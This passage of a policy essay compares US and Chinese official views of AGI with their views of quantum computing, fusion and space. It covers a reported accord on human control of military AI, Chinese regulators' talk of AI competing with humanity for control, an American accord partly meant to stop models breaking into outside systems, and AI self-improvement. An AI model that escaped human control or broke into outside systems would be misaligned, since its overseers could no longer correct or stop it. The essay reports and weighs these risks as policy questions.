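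China's official record of the meeting is short. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. His reported remarks repeat his July position and don't mention armed forces. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the military agreement.

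Bessent's words could also describe two different rules. The first would require people to be involved in every military decision, so a drone could not choose a target by itself. The second, which he described later in the interview, would require their involvement only in launching a major operation, so a general could approve the attack and let machines choose every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

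This understanding covers far more situations than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. Whatever they think about AGI, neither government wants a machine to start a war on its behalf, so this is still a real point of agreement if Bessent reported it accurately.

### Who would slow down?

The two governments now hold fairly similar views on whether AI could escape human control, though Beijing has been more explicit in writing. China's regulator has described AI competing with humanity for control, and Xi himself has adopted the principle of human control. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and says "we have to watch it". His administration's Accord with American companies reflects a modest form of the same worry, as it is partly meant to stop models from breaking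 into outside systems.

Neither government has said when it expects the danger to become serious. Both plainly expect accidents with autonomous agents now, since they would otherwise have little use for an incident channel. But the Chinese regulator placed its takeover scenario "in the future", and even the *Qiushi* warning, at least as summarised, has no date. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If officials think the same way, they might expect AI to do most people's jobs and still see little risk of losing control of it. A machine about as clever as its supervisors would be easier to stop than a much cleverer one.

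Both governments refuse to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. China's foreign ministry treated the suggestion of slowing down as an attack. Each government also uses the other's AI as a reason to go faster. When Anthropic revealed Mythos, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Zhipu said it had. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that fears the other side's AI may therefore build its own more quickly instead of becoming more cautious.

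Thompson often hears Americans argue that their country should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Beijing's current statements support the last claim. But the proposals Beijing has heard came mostly from American companies and commentators, at least one of whom also wanted to keep China short of chips. The argument is hard to test because Trump's government has never publicly offered to slow American AI if China did the same, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond.

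Beijing might also restrain its companies for its own reasons. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has moved between prioritizing growth and prioritizing control since 2017 as the country's view of its technological and economic strength has changed. If that pattern holds, Chinese leaders might become stricter once they feel they have caught up. Washington would have trouble telling whether they were worried about losing control of AI or about the Party losing control of the companies that make it.

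## Why quantum, fusion and space produce more agreement

Chan observes that Beijing and Washington see similar stakes in quantum, fusion and space, but he doesn't explain why. Scholars of technology and rivalry between states offer partial answers. Most of them wrote before his essay and about other questions, so applying their ideas to his comparison requires inference. The scores in the table below are also inferred.

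Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, asked when a technology deserves the attention of a country's top leaders. (Ding later wrote the book on diffusion.) They proposed a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how useful the technology is to the economy or the armed forces. Externality is how much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm or military service that pays for it, which would therefore invest too little on its own. Nationalization is how much of that benefit stays in one country instead of spreading to its rivals. Since the formula multiplies the three, a technology that scores near zero on any of them isn't strategic. Basic medical research, for example, scores low on nationalization because its benefits cross borders easily.

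Under the formula, two governments can agree that AI is vital and still disagree about AGI. Officials will score AGI high on nationalization if they expect it to give its owner a lasting lead, and low if they expect other countries to copy it within months. They have less reason to disagree about quantum code-breaking, because a country that reads its rival's secrets clearly gains at the rival's expense.

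### Five features that might explain it

Governments may agree more easily about a technology when everyone can tell whether it works. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that the atomic bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and the weapon changed the world at once. AGI has neither property, according to the essay. If AGI is defined by its economic effects, nobody will know it has arrived until companies have spent years adopting it. A definition based on a system's inner workings is hard to check, and one based on test scores encourages developers to build for the test. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a small improvement.

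Quantum computing, fusion and space have clearer tests than artificial general intelligence. Anyone can check that a quantum computer has factored a number by multiplying the two primes it found, and people can watch a Moon landing live. Fusion is slightly harder to check, because a laboratory can report the energy gain in its fuel and leave out the electricity its lasers used, but physicists can measure both.

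Without a test for AGI, even experts in one country disagree by decades about how close it is. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), each contributor could define the term. Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner suggests replacing the term with a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research.

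Policymakers may also disagree less about a technology when it relates to something governments already worry about. Fusion would supply energy, satellites help armies, and quantum computers threaten secrets. *Democratization of Quantum Technologies* (2022) reports that Chinese scientists were already studying quantum cryptography before Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. China had been a leader in the field by quantity of research since 2007.

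AI fits an older category too. In *Artificial intelligence, international competition and the balance of power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz thought it much more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, treats it as a general-purpose technology that also matters for national security, and argues that such technologies follow their own pattern of politics. Beijing seems to find these categories sufficient, and those who think AGI needs a new one are mainly American. Chan ends his essay by calling the United States the outlier, since much of the world seems to see AI as Beijing does. If he is right, explaining the disagreement is mostly a matter of explaining why Washington thinks AGI needs a new category.

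The source of funding could matter because a government that funds a technology has to decide what it wants and write it down. Drezner (2019) argues in *Technological change and international relations* that a technology's political effects depend partly on how much the public sector drives innovation. Governments are the main customers for Moon landings, and they pay for much of the research in quantum physics and fusion. Asia Times reported that in March 2025 China launched a national venture fund of 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) with quantum computing among its targets. American companies, by contrast, chose AGI as a goal themselves, so Washington never had to specify what it wanted.

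Long timelines are a poor explanation for why the two governments agree about these technologies. Fusion is a long way off, but both expect to land people on the Moon within a few years, and a quantum computer that can break encryption is starting to look less distant.

The remaining possible explanation is that AI might improve itself, whereas nobody claims that a fusion reactor or a Moon rocket will design its own successor. AI may speed up research in those fields, but the reactors and rockets would not be improving themselves. AI Snake Oil doubts that even AI can accelerate its own development without limit, because researchers would still need real-world data and computing power, and might keep concentrating on popular ideas. The essay acknowledges that this could be wrong and recommends watching for early signs of self-improvement. Without self-improvement, a small lead in AI looks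 much less decisive.

| Feature | AGI | Quantum | Fusion | Space | Does it separate AGI from the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal has an agreed test | No | Yes, for code-breaking | Yes, if everyone measures the same gain | Yes, for a landing | Yes |
| The stakes fit older categories | Partly | Yes: secrecy | Yes: energy supply | Yes: military position and prestige | Partly |
| Governments are the main funders or customers | No | Yes in China, partly in the US | Yes in China, partly in the US | Yes | Only weakly |
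| Both sides accept long timelines | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody claims that it improves itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AGI differs most clearly from quantum, fusion and space in its lack of a test and in the claim that it could improve itself, but four technologies are too few to show which difference matters more. Ordinary AI is a useful fifth case. It has no agreed endpoint either, and *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning would look like. Yet Chan said on Brookings' podcast that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", and both governments expect AI to bring growth and military strength and have plans to spread its use.

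The division within Washington also suggests that the belief in AI self-improvement probably does more to create the disagreement with Beijing than the lack of a test for AGI does. David Sacks had no better test than Biden's advisers, but he rejected the idea of a rapid take-off and wanted to win customers, a kind of contest that Beijing would recognise. The lack of a test helps the disagreement last, because no result would oblige either side to admit it was wrong.

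### Code-breaking also rewards the first

The Chinese and American governments largely agree about quantum computers, even though there is a prize for coming first. The first country able to break common encryption could read years of its rivals' stored messages. Wilson Center's *The Innovation Race* says quantum technologies could upend the geopolitical balance of power, much as Americans say of AGI. Both governments accept that the danger is real and are preparing for it, which suggests that a prize for coming first is not enough to divide them.

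The difference may be that a country can protect itself from code-breaking by changing its encryption, without building a quantum computer. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) presents this change as an urgent solution to adversaries who collect encrypted data now to read later. Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, measures the urgency by adding the years a country needs to change its encryption to the years its secrets must stay secret. If a capable quantum computer will arrive sooner than that total, some secrets are already at risk. For example, a navy that needs five years to switch and must keep its submarine designs secret for fifteen is in danger from any such computer built within twenty years.

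Two governments can therefore disagree about whether the machine will arrive in 2032 or 2042 and still do the same thing today. They have no such option with AGI. According to the American race argument, the only protection against a rival's AGI is a better one, so the date matters a great deal.

The governments also don't need to see each other's progress in order to agree. Kreps stresses that AI lacks visible indicators such as missile counts, because the important advances are in data, code and private computers. Progress in code-breaking could be just as hard to see. A country that broke its rival's encryption would want to keep it secret. After the Second World War, Britain hid how thoroughly it had read German ciphers for almost thirty years. Secrecy may make the AGI rivalry more dangerous, but it doesn't explain why the two governments disagree only about AGI.

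Some scholars think countries could also defend themselves against AGI. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI won't let a country safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker couldn't rehearse such a complicated strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even an enormous lead in AI wouldn't make it safe to invade a nuclear power.

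Chinese leaders who agreed with Fearon could see AGI much as both governments see code-breaking, as something that gives the winner a serious advantage but that a prepared rival can survive. This would explain why they are calm even if they think AGI is possible and near. But no public Chinese document sets out this reasoning, and Fearon's argument is mainly about nuclear war, so it is less reassuring for a government worried about losing its export industries or having its power grid hacked.

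### Fusion has private investors too

American fusion companies, like AI companies, depend on private capital and have something to gain from talk of a race with China. But private funding alone doesn't seem to explain why Washington sees AGI as a decisive race. Although some members of Congress talk about fusion that way, the government's fusion roadmap doesn't present it as one.

Private funding for AI is far larger than for fusion. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about as much every five days as American fusion companies had attracted in total by October 2025. CSIS calculates that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, America's GDP would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. By contrast, presidents don't have to worry that disappointing news about fusion will cause a recession. The scale of private funding may therefore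 explain why officials in Washington hear so much about AGI, even if the existence of such funding doesn't explain what they believe.

Fusion investors also have more ways to check what they have bought. Instruments will measure whether Commonwealth Fusion Systems' SPARC machine reaches its target energy gain. A delay would be embarrassing, but it wouldn't start an argument about what fusion means. If a Chinese company developed fusion power first, American manufacturers might lose export orders, as Western makers of solar panels did, but an American utility could still build its own plant ten years later and get the same electricity from it.

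### A Moon race that one side denies

Both countries have set dates for putting people on the Moon, but only American officials readily call it a race. Policymakers can evidently agree about what a technology is worth without agreeing that they are in a race.

*Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022) helps to explain the difference by separating races for security from races for prestige, in which countries compete to look superior. An achievement brings prestige if few others can match it, it is dramatic enough for everyone to notice, and non-experts understand it. A Moon landing meets all three conditions, but a more efficient way to correct errors in quantum computers doesn't, however important it is.

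Barnhart adds that the leading country in a prestige race usually needs to keep looking superior. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, so it would be embarrassed if China got there before American astronauts returned. China would be the second country to land people there whether it arrived before or after the Americans returned, so Beijing has less to lose and less reason to talk about a race. Denying a race isn't unique to China. An older article in E-International Relations, written when NASA was planning an asteroid mission, said that the real space race was among Asian countries and that America was racing only against its own lack of political will.

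America's spending on space also doesn't match its talk of a space race. According to Barnhart, Washington spent over 4% of the federal budget on space and technology at the height of its contest with the Soviet Union. NASA now receives less than 0.5%.

Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares Washington's approach to AI with the Cold War space race, describing both as contests with one finish line and one winner. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) notes that victories in such races didn't last long or mean much. But part of the resemblance may come from America's lead in both fields, since a country with a lead to lose has more reason than a follower to describe any competition as a race.

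This weakens one kind of evidence for Chan's puzzle. That Beijing doesn't describe AGI as a race would mean little by itself, since it doesn't describe the Moon as one either, yet is preparing to land there. The absence of an AGI programme comparable to the Moon programme is much better evidence.

### Has anyone looked closely enough?

A sceptic could reply that the two governments seem to agree about quantum, fusion and space mainly because fewer people have looked for disagreement. Analysts have argued for years over the meaning of 通用人工智能 in a single Politburo sentence, while Chinese official language about fusion gets far less attention. If an essay like Chan's had been written in 2021, before ChatGPT, it might well have listed AI among the technologies the two governments agreed on.

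*Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies* (2025) reviews research on the geopolitics of quantum technology, much of which uses the United States and China as the main example. Some researchers ask whether describing the technology as a security concern becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy that encourages nationalism and competition. If it does, the two governments may agree about quantum partly because each has learned from the other to treat it as a security concern.

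However, much of the evidence is thin. *Can Quantum Physics Help Fight Climate Change?* (2025) found that press releases from China, Canada and the United States all emphasised national sovereignty and defence. Its Chinese example is a scientist's boast that only China had achieved superiority in quantum computing, which does not show what China would lose by falling behind. *Democratization of Quantum Technologies* calls it "widely accepted" that a quantum arms race is under way and cites one article in support.

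A fair test would compare Chinese and American documents of similar rank on all four technologies. Readers who didn't know what result to expect would ask the same questions of each document: what the technology is for, when it should work, what happens to the country that comes second, and how long a lead would last. If the governments agreed only about what quantum, fusion and space are for, the sceptic would be right, because they also agree about what AI is for. Quantum would probably show the most agreement, since Xi and Trump have expressed much the same ambition for it. Fusion would probably show the least, because neither government says much about the consequences of coming second.

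Spending would provide a second check on whether the two governments agree, since a government can call fusion vital without spending much on it. Stronger evidence of agreement would be both governments cutting other research to reach a fusion target sooner, or both refusing to share the same component with foreign laboratories. They still work together on ITER, which suggests that neither expects fusion to decide the rivalry.

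Agreement may also break down once one side succeeds. American leaders began their expensive space race only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. If Chinese astronauts reach the Moon first, Washington may treat it as a national defeat while Beijing describes it as one step in a long programme. The NSA's December warning about encryption is an earlier test of whether agreement lasts. If Chinese agencies respond to AI-assisted code-breaking with the same urgency, the two governments will still agree about secrecy after a development that neither had planned for.
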